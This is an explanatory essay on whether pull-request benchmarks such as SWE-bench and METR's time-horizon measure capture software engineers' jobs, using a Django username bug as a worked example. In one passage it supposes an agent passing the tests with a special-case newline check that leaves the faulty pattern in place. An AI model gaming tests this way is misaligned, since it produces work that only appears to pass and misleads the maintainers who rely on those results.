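# Do pull-request benchmarks measure what software engineers do at work?

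## How pull-request benchmarks work and what is inferred from them

A pull-request benchmark tests AI coding agents on tasks built from past changes to real software. An agent is an AI model that works in steps with tools such as a file editor and a command line. For each task, the agent receives a description of a problem and a copy of the software project as it stood before the original change, and it has to write its own change. An attempt succeeds if it passes automated tests, and an agent's pass rate is the share of tasks on which it succeeds. The best-known pull-request benchmark is SWE-bench, which a group at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023. Two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, followed in 2024 and 2025.

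People often read these pass rates as a sign of how much of a software engineer's job AI could do unaided. That inference depends on several assumptions, which are easier to see in a full example of one task.

### One issue from report to release

Programmers write software as text files of instructions, called source code. A project keeps these files, with a history of every change, in a repository, and many projects make theirs public on the website GitHub. A user can file an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a request for a change. Somebody then writes a patch, a list of lines to remove from the code and lines to add, and submits it as a pull request. In code review, other programmers read the patch, ask questions and request corrections. If a maintainer, who has authority to accept or reject changes, is satisfied, they merge the patch into the project, and users get it with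 the next release.

Most projects also keep automated tests, small programs that run one piece of the software and compare the result with the right answer. A test for a calculator might add 2 and 2 and fail unless the result is 4. Programmers rerun the tests after each change, partly to check whether a fix in one place has broken something elsewhere.

One example comes from Django, a free toolkit for building websites. Robert Grosse filed an issue titled *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checks each new username against a pattern that permits letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python, the language Django is written in, matches either the end of the text or the position just before a final newline, the invisible character that starts a new line. Django therefore accepted usernames that ended in a newline, which look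 the same on screen as those without one. Grosse explained the cause, proposed using `\A` and `\Z` to mark the start and end of the pattern instead, and added that he did not know how to post a patch officially.

Someone at the project marked the issue as accepted, and a contributor, Ryan Schave, took it on. A reviewer pointed out that the patch's tests did not cover a newline at the start of a name. Schave found that the old opening symbol already rejected such names and put it back, so only the end of the pattern changed. The project closed the issue as fixed, and Django's published code now has `\Z` at the end of both username patterns, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets.

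The same episode is also a benchmark task. A copy of the task's record on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, contains the code just before the fix, Grosse's text, the two-line patch, the changes to the tests and the names of the tests used to grade a solution. The task omits much of what the people involved did.

| Step in the project | In the benchmark task |
|---|---|
| Grosse reports the problem | Kept: the agent receives this text |
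| The project decides that it is a bug worth fixing | Dropped: the task presupposes a yes |
| A contributor takes the issue on | Dropped |
| The code before the fix | Kept: the agent works on this copy |
| The contributor writes a patch | Kept: the agent writes its own, without seeing the original |
| The contributor writes tests | Kept, but only for grading: the agent does not see them |
| A reviewer objects and the contributor revises | Dropped |
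| A maintainer merges the patch and the project releases it | Dropped |

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes step by step how an agent worked on this bug. The agent searched for the file, opened it and identified the behaviour of the dollar sign as the cause. Its first two scripts for reproducing the fault crashed because Django's settings were missing. It then edited one line for each of the two patterns and ran a third script, which confirmed that both now rejected a name ending in a newline. It never demonstrated the fault on the old code. The agent used both of Grosse's symbols, including the one the human contributor had removed after the reviewer's question. The two versions behave identically, so no test of usernames could distinguish them. Whether the extra change was worth making is a small question of the kind people settle in review.

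### Building and grading the tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* by turning pull requests into thousands of tasks with little manual work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, chosen because popular projects tend to be better maintained and have more tests. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. The last condition matters for grading because a contributor who edits the tests has probably added one that checks whether the issue is fixed.

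Old code seldom runs on a new computer without preparation, so the SWE-bench creators built a packaged environment (a Docker image) for each task, according to their website, with the project installed at the version from which the pull request started. They then ran the tests twice, first with only the pull request's test changes and then with the rest of its changes added. A test that fails on the first run and passes on the second is called a fail-to-pass test, and it is evidence that the problem existed and that the patch fixed it. Jimenez and colleagues discarded every candidate that had no such test or would not install or run. Of the 90,000 pull requests, 2,294 remained, or about one in forty.

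Django's test file *test_validators.py* contains an example of a fail-to-pass test. The file lists usernames that Django must reject. In an older Django release archived by the Linux distribution Debian, the list includes "jean marc", with a space. A later release, also archived by Debian, adds one entry, the word "trailingnewline" with a newline after it. The test with the longer list fails with the old pattern, because Django accepts the added name, and passes with the repaired pattern.

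Tests that pass both before and after the original change are called pass-to-pass tests. They detect whether a new change breaks something that already worked. For the username task, they include checks that Django still rejects passwords that are too short. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

Evaluation software then applies the agent's patch to the old code and runs both groups of tests. The attempt counts as a success only if every test passes, and nobody reads the code. Jimenez and colleagues report that, on average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines, and the original patch changed 33 lines in one or two files. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the right lines. Claude 2, the best model in their first experiments, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

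### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

Automatic collection let in tasks that nobody could fairly be expected to solve. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reported that the library ignored a certain setting and asked whether that was intended. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that contributors had agreed on in the pull-request discussion, which the agent could not see. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to look for such cases in 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of the three raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, with the same 12 projects and the same grading as the original benchmark.

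The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also mostly short. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the developers expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark from Scale AI with larger changes, contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. Most published scores use the public set of 731 tasks from 11 projects. Another 858 tasks are kept private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones, and the remaining 276 come from the private code of start-up companies. The researchers left out small edits, and the original patches average 107 lines across four files.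 They also dropped the requirement of a linked issue. Instead, they built tasks from pairs of consecutive saved versions of a project, and people wrote the task descriptions from whatever notes, issues and discussions they could find.

Those descriptions are much more detailed than an ordinary issue. One task is to add Google Books as an extra source of book data in Open Library, an online catalogue. It comes with a list of requirements, one of which is that the software should log a warning and skip the book when Google returns several matches for one book number. On a working team, somebody has to think of that case and decide how to handle it. When Deng and colleagues withheld the requirements, along with the list of names that the code must use to pass the tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions that are structured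 differently. That is plausible, but agents may also make worse choices without the requirements, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Scores on the public set have since risen to 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit that also judged about 30% of the tasks to be faulty. OpenAI attributes the faults to the use of issues and pull requests, which were "originally created for human collaboration" and do not always separate cleanly into a task description and tests for grading solutions.

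### From a pass rate to a share of a job

The creators of these benchmarks hope to learn about models' autonomy. Jimenez and colleagues call progress on SWE-bench a step towards models that are more "practical, intelligent, and autonomous", and OpenAI has used the scores as one of several measures of how far its models could act on their own. Concluding from these scores that a model can do a software engineer's job requires a chain of four claims: a change that passes the tests is acceptable; the tasks represent coding work; coding work represents the job; and a model that succeeds on separate tasks can do the whole job unaided.

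Passing the tests is some evidence that a patch is acceptable, because the tests belong to changes that maintainers merged. But a test covers only what its writer thought to check. An agent could pass the tests by leaving Django's faulty pattern alone and adding a special check for newlines to each validator, though a maintainer might well send that patch back. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that tests alone are not enough, because they found that models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than people's.

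The case for treating the tasks as a sample of coding work is that real users reported the problems and real projects adopted the fixes, but the sample is far from random. SWE-bench includes a change only if someone described the problem in writing, someone wrote a test for it and a maintainer accepted it. Verified also requires the description to be clear. Brand and Denain argue that these filters favour small, isolated bugs. The filters also exclude abandoned experiments and changes whose success no test could detect.

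Conclusions about the whole job must also cover the rows of the table that the benchmark omits. In the Django example, this work included judging the issue and reviewing the patch. One could argue that an agent able to find the right two lines among hundreds of thousands also has most of what a reviewer needs, so the pass rate would be evidence of more than it directly measures. The benchmarks offer no way to check this, and Deng and colleagues list code review and teamwork as topics for future research.

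A benchmark score combines results from separate tasks. Each task begins with a fresh copy of the code, so a poor decision on one cannot make the next one harder, as it can in work on a single product. If ten steps each depended on the one before, and an agent got each right 80% of the time independently of the others, it would complete all ten about 11% of the time. The rate would be higher if the agent could notice a mistake and go back to fix it, so how well agents sustain long work has to be measured directly. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) attempts this with 20 long tasks, on which agents use an average of 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In June 2026 the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

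The chain can also take the form of a sum. Divide an engineer's working time into activities such as writing changes, reviewing other people's, planning and answering users. Let tᵢ be the share of time that activity i takes, so that all the shares add up to 1. Let aᵢ be its autonomous completion rate, the fraction of that activity, measured in working time, that AI could finish to an acceptable standard with no human help between the request and the result. The share of the job that AI could do unaided is then

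S = t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … + tₙaₙ

A pull-request benchmark estimates one of the rates, the value of *a* for writing the kinds of changes it contains. It does not estimate the other rates or the time shares.

Suppose, for illustration, that writing changes takes 30% of an engineer's time and that agents can complete 80% of it unaided. That work contributes 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, to S, the share of the whole job that agents can do. S is 24% if agents can do none of the work in the other 70% of the time, and 94% if they can do all of it. Treating the 80% as the share of the whole job assumes that the rates for everything else also average 80%. Even if agents could complete all the change-writing unaided, S could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

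Even the one rate that the benchmark estimates needs care, because a pass rate is a share of tasks, while the formula uses shares of time. An agent that solved every task in SWE-bench Verified that developers estimated at under an hour, and none of the 45 longer ones, would have a pass rate of 91%. If we weight each task by the middle of its estimated range, and use five hours for the three tasks estimated at more than four, that agent would have done about 61% of the work.

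The time shares come from a job in which people write most of the code. If engineers have to check every patch an agent submits, they spend more of their day reviewing, and the old shares no longer describe the job.

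## The case that the scores track engineering ability

People who rely on benchmark scores make two claims. The weaker one is that the scores rank AI models by coding ability and show how that ability is changing. The stronger one is that the scores measure the share of an engineer's job that AI could take over.

Most organisations that build or publish the tests make only the modest claim. OpenAI reports scores with each model release to track progress, and uses them to help decide whether a model is safe to deploy. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, rejects the strong claim. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an agent that manages eight-hour tasks could not automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Forecasters come closest to the strong claim. The AI Futures Project, the group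 behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has used trends on coding tests to estimate when AI could replace a company's software engineers.

### Real tasks and general skills

Much of the case rests on the tasks coming from real software projects. In the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) object that many AI benchmarks contain "artificial rather than economically valuable tasks". Pull-request benchmarks largely avoid this problem. For example, somebody noticed that Django accepted faulty usernames, and its maintainers thought the repair worth releasing. An agent that makes an equivalent repair has done work that would otherwise have needed a person.

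METR also tried agents on a small set of its own pull requests, which the models could not have seen in training, and timed people on the same work. Contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, which was worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes might take a contractor 50 minutes to three hours, and it is about as hard for an agent as other tasks that take that long. On this evidence, an agent that succeeds on real pull requests resembles a capable newcomer more than an experienced engineer, much of whose value lies in already knowing the code.

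The tasks also require skills that are useful beyond the benchmark, such as reading a large, unfamiliar codebase, locating a fault and interpreting program output. In the first SWE-bench experiments, a search program selected files that looked relevant, and the model wrote a patch from them without running anything. That approach scored 1.96%. The same research group then built SWE-agent, which let a model search the project, edit files and run commands. It scored 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website. A newer model probably accounts for some of the gain, but the tools let it test its guesses.

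Kwa and colleagues examined records of AI agents' failed attempts at tasks. In 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. o1, a later OpenAI model, did this in only 2 of 32 failures. The researchers attribute agents' progress mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. All of these would help with ordinary debugging. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves, and both situations are common in ordinary work.

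### How the scores have risen

SWE-bench scores started at 1.96% in October 2023 and reached 12.47% with SWE-agent in 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from about 64% in April 2025 to 75% that August, according to a comment in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Scores were much lower at first on SWE-Bench Pro, which requires larger code changes and uses different projects, but OpenAI reports that the best result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

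Supporters can argue that agents that had only learned the quirks of the older test would have stayed near the bottom of the new one. The rapid rise in scores on Pro fits that argument. But scores could also have risen because developers trained their models on many similar tasks and the models became good at that type of problem. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

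The faults in SWE-Bench Pro can explain only part of the rise in scores. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a score of 80.3% must include passes on some broken tasks. But those tasks could account for at most about 30 of the 57 percentage points gained, so at least about 27 points came from sound ones. OpenAI has nevertheless withdrawn its recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

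Some score increases come from the software around a model. Epoch AI upgraded its tools, test environments and usage limits in February 2026 and retested key models. The models had not changed, but their performance improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. An employer would benefit from better tools too, so these gains shouldn't be dismissed, but they are a reason to distrust small differences between scores from different laboratories.

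Nor has every harder test fallen, as the low scores on SWE-Marathon in June 2026 show.

### Whether different tests measure a common ability

If success on many kinds of coding work depended on the same underlying ability, a score on one kind would help predict performance on the others. Epoch AI makes a similar assumption in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Such a scale is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest.

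Kwa and colleagues found that different models tended to succeed on the same METR tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. This suggests that much of what makes a task hard is the same from one model to another. But the tasks came from one collection, so the result does not establish that separate benchmarks measure the same thing.

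Performance on different tests also appears to rise together. METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on several measures around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Two scores can rise together without depending on the same skill. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age, for example, but shoe size is not a test of vocabulary. Newer AI models generally have more computing power and training behind them, and they improve at many things at once. A better test would compare models released at about the same time and check whether those with higher benchmark scores also do better at reviewing code or planning a project.

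Coding and mathematics may also be unusual because a computer can check the answers. This lets developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR found that the level of ability differed between fields even where the growth was similar. A model's coding score can therefore be a fair sign that it is improving in other fields but a poor estimate of how good it is in them.

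### METR's time horizon

A pass rate has no natural unit, and it stops being useful as scores approach 100%. METR's alternative, the time horizon, expresses an agent's ability in human working time. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, usually in much less time.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules worked out from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a financial trading simulator run 30 times faster.

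The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time. Each AI agent then made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers fitted this curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel, so the predicted chance of success is 50%.

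GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points determine the curve, which predicts success on about 26% of attempts at an eight-hour task. The curve describes averages, and results on individual tasks vary widely. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

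From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days). GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and more recent models have far longer ones.

| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
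| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The growth has been faster than at least one careful forecast predicted. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with roughly a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that prediction much too conservative.

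The individual values are much less certain than they appear in the table. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. METR had already acknowledged this problem in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy the estimate was. METR responded by expanding its set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

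The table's last row comes from press reports of that update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months but adds that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, on which the results were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them were useful.

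Two outside analyses help show which parts of the method are solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a horizon that doubles steadily need not reflect steady progress.

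Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' estimates of how long each fix would take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect the developers underestimated how long the easiest fixes would take, which would make older models look weaker than they were and the improvement look faster. The trend held on both sets of tasks, but its speed depended heavily on the choice of tasks and who estimated the times.

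### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

Forecasters extend the trend until it reaches a task length they consider important. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees typically start to be useful after about a month. That is about six and a half doublings from o3's 110 minutes, which would take 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. The researchers' central estimate, from the trend across all their models, was mid-2029. They made it conditional on the results carrying over to real work, where tasks are seldom scored automatically.

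*AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025, set a more demanding goal. Its *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of its two methods, the forecasters decided what time horizon such a system would need and extended METR's trend to that point. They allowed for a shorter doubling time, for AI speeding up its own development, and for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The other method started from the date when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the abilities that the benchmark leaves out. All of the forecasts gave a substantial chance of superhuman coding in 2027, according to *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*.

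A reasonable defence of this approach is that when growth is exponential, even a large measurement error changes the forecast date only modestly. If true horizons were ten times shorter than METR's, agents would need 3.3 extra doublings, which would take about 13 months if each doubling takes four months. This argument works much better for predicting when AI will reach some level than for estimating how much of a job it can do today, because a tenfold error matters a great deal to that estimate.

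The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best score by then was about 75%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario was therefore right about the direction of progress but overestimated its speed, at least through mid-2026.

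The group has since changed its target to an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That is a claim about jobs, so someone has to decide what time horizon would be enough, because no benchmark result can supply that number. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo had just lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

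By August the group was more doubtful. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method "has huge weaknesses", and that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They had changed their minds because METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly due to AI.

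## The case that most of the job lies outside the benchmarks

Many researchers accept that AI agents have become good at writing code changes, but doubt that this work makes up most of an engineer's job. Their reasons predate the benchmarks. Between 1975 and 1996, the computer scientists Frederick Brooks, Peter Naur and Meir Lehman each argued that writing code is a small or comparatively easy part of software development. Brooks wrote about deciding what to build and the effort a team spends on communication. Naur wrote about what programmers know but cannot write down, and Lehman about the changes that software needs for as long as people use it.

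### Deciding what to build

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties lie in working out the concepts, such as what data a program holds, how its parts relate and what it should do in each case. Accidental difficulties, which are not inherent in software, arise in expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a real machine. Earlier advances, such as high-level programming languages, had mostly removed accidental difficulties. Brooks believed that the essential ones by then took most of the time, in which case even a tool that eliminated all the accidental work would bring only a limited gain.

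Django's developers had already decided that usernames could contain letters, digits and a few symbols. The username bug came only from a mistake in expressing that rule in Python. That mistake was an accidental difficulty in Brooks's sense, and an agent could fix it. Deciding which characters to allow was an essential difficulty, because it requires weighing, for example, the convenience of people who write their names in other alphabets against the risk that two different usernames will look the same.

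Brooks expected AI to change little about this: "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." Part of the difficulty is that clients do not know in enough detail what they want, and seldom know which questions they need to answer. Even a request to make the new system work like the old paper one is too simple, because clients never want exactly that. Brooks thought they could not state the exact requirements of a modern product before trying some versions of it.

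He also noted that program verification, even with a perfect mathematical proof, establishes only that a program meets its specification. A benchmark's tests have the same limit. If the specification is wrong, a patch that passes every test gives users something they did not want.

The essay relies on argument and experience, and does not measure how engineers divide their time between the two kinds of difficulty. The AI Brooks had in mind was speech recognition, image recognition and programs that applied rules collected from experts. Today's agents do more than express other people's decisions. To find a fault among hundreds of thousands of lines, an agent has to work out how a program's concepts fit together, which Brooks would have counted as part of the essence. High pass rates are evidence of progress on some essential difficulties, but only where somebody else has set the goal.

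### Where a benchmark task begins

The tasks in a pull-request benchmark come from merged changes with tests. By the time a change is merged, people have settled what they want, and the tests record that decision. Proposals that nobody could agree on never reach the benchmark. Much of the difficulty may therefore be over before an agent starts work.

Efforts to make the benchmarks fairer have strengthened this selection. OpenAI removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, but resolving vague requests is part of an engineer's job. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the 26 software benchmarks that developers used in 39 major model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, the agent receives a specification and can assume that it is correct and complete. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026, and the researchers argue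 that the main obstacle is now designing specifications.

Their example comes from Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. Suppose four graphics processors are available and two AI training jobs each need all four. If Kubernetes gives two to each job, each waits for the other and neither can start. Gang scheduling prevents this by giving a job either everything it needs at once or nothing.

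A contributor proposed adding gang scheduling to Kubernetes, and expert reviewers found serious flaws in the proposal. Kubernetes would still have reserved processors one at a time, so two jobs could still have blocked each other. Each application would have chosen how long to hold processors while it waited, although Kubernetes normally leaves control of shared resources to administrators. The proposal also left open whether one part of an application could start if another part could not. An agent could have implemented the proposal exactly, passed every test derived from it and left the original problem unsolved.

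Within a year, developers had merged at least 23 pull requests to build, test or refine the feature and its supporting code, totaling about 32,800 lines of changes. The tasks in a benchmark made from those pull requests would begin after the experts had found the flaws.

The selection argument is stronger for large features than for small repairs. The design discussions that Hamblin and colleagues collected average 94 comments from 15 reviewers, whereas the username fix needed a short review and a decision that the bug was real. How much difficulty the benchmarks leave out therefore depends on how much of an engineer's work resembles the Kubernetes case.

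Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025), Gu, Jain and colleagues catalogue many kinds of engineering work besides generating code. They hope AI will take over most routine development, leaving people to decide what to build and how to balance difficult trade-offs. Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, wrote in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* (2025) that several important activities, including code review, have no widely adopted benchmark. Chandra also noted that some SWE-bench issues contain a sketch of the solution, so the person who reported the problem had done part of the thinking.

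### What programmers know about a program

An agent working on a benchmark task has the code and a written description. Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that no amount of such text contains everything a programmer needs. He held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. A person who has a theory can do a task well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

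Programmers with a theory of their program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it takes the form it does. They can also change the program well, because they recognise when a new demand resembles something it already does. Naur thought nobody could write rules for this sense of similarity, any more than for recognising a face.

His main example was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and had the full code, extensive design notes and advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. They had overlooked facilities already in its structure, even though the documentation discussed them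 at length. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many different kinds had made it ineffective.

Naur observed that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that produce the correct behaviour, but that only some of those ways fit the program's design. Tests check behaviour, so they might have passed both group B's original proposals and group A's better ones.

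Naur went further and said that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if people still run it. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone. This is the weakest part of the argument because it rests on a philosophical claim about what people can put into words, supported by a few cases that Naur or people he knew had experienced.

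Agents now regularly make correct changes to unfamiliar projects using only the text. This does not refute Naur, because group B also produced a working compiler. He was concerned with what happens to a program after years of changes by people who do not understand its design. METR found a large gap in speed between maintainers and newcomers, which suggests that such understanding is valuable, but does not show that a newcomer, human or AI, could never acquire it from the code.

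### Communication within a team

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as they can when harvesting wheat. Programmers have to learn about a project before they can contribute, and then keep their work consistent with everyone else's, so a software project that takes three people four months will not necessarily take 12 people one month.

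If each person's part requires separate coordination with every other person's, the number of communication paths in a team of *n* people is

n(n − 1)/2

In a team of n people, each person has n − 1 colleagues. Multiplying by n counts every pair twice, once for each member, so the formula divides by two. A team of three has 3 × 2/2 = 3 paths, and a team of ten has 10 × 9/2 = 45. The larger team has a little over three times as many people but 15 times as many paths.

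"Oversimplifying outrageously", Brooks stated the law that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." His example is a project planned to take three people four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while only the other two make progress. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain, and five people have one month to do it. Dividing the work again among five people causes further losses.

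There are 45 paths only if all ten people must coordinate with one another. A company could reduce the total to 21 by splitting them into two groups of five, each with ten internal paths, and appointing one person in each group to deal with the other group. The formula also doesn't measure the hours people spend on each path, which depend on how tightly the parts of the program fit together.

In a typical pull-request benchmark, an agent works on a task that somebody else has already separated from the rest of the project, and nobody else is changing the code at the same time. Deng and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks could include conflicting changes by different people to the same code. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes a similar gap in the tests used to forecast the automation of AI research. Adjusting a small model is very different from coordinating five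 projects at once, across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success.

### Living with a change

Pull-request benchmarks cover some maintenance, because repairing faults in released software is one of its main forms. *Software maintenance*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, divides maintenance into the four standard types. The table adds how well the benchmarks cover each.

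| Type of maintenance | Purpose | Example | Coverage in pull-request benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Repair faults that people have discovered | Making Django reject usernames that end in a newline | Good |
| Adaptive | Keep software usable when its surroundings change | Updating a program after a change to the operating system | Limited, because each task runs in a fixed environment |
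| Perfective | Improve the software for its users, or make it faster or easier to change | Reorganising code that has become hard to follow | Partial, because tests can check some improvements but not others |
| Preventive | Repair hidden faults before they cause failures | Closing a security hole that nobody has exploited | Only where somebody has found the fault and written a test for it |

The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), adds a fifth type, additive maintenance, for new functions. The SWE-Bench Pro task of adding Google Books to Open Library would belong there. The standard's definition of maintenance also includes training and running a help desk, neither of which involves a patch.

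SWE-bench almost completely excludes refactoring, an important kind of maintenance in which engineers reorganise code without changing what it does. Every task needs a test that fails before the change and passes after it, and refactoring normally produces none. Refactoring is also hard to grade because, as Gu and colleagues point out, its purpose is often to make code easier to read or extend, and the right choice depends on the project. For example, many engineers wait until the same code appears in three places before they combine the copies, because combining them too early can make a program harder to understand.

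Refactoring has a central place in the work of Lehman, who began studying how programs change while at IBM in the late 1960s. Lehman (1996), in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, set out eight laws for software that does a job in the real world, as opposed to a program that solves a fixed mathematical problem. Four of them concern the need for maintenance:

- **Continuing change:** people must keep adapting a program that is in use, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
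- **Increasing complexity:** a program becomes more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this.
- **Continuing growth:** a program needs more and more functions to keep its users satisfied.
- **Declining quality:** users will think that a program is getting worse unless people maintain it rigorously and adapt it to new conditions.

Lehman's explanation is that every program contains assumptions about the world, and the world changes. Part of the change comes from the program itself, because people work differently once they have it. Engineers then have to divide their effort between adding functions and limiting complexity. If they let complexity grow, each later change becomes harder.

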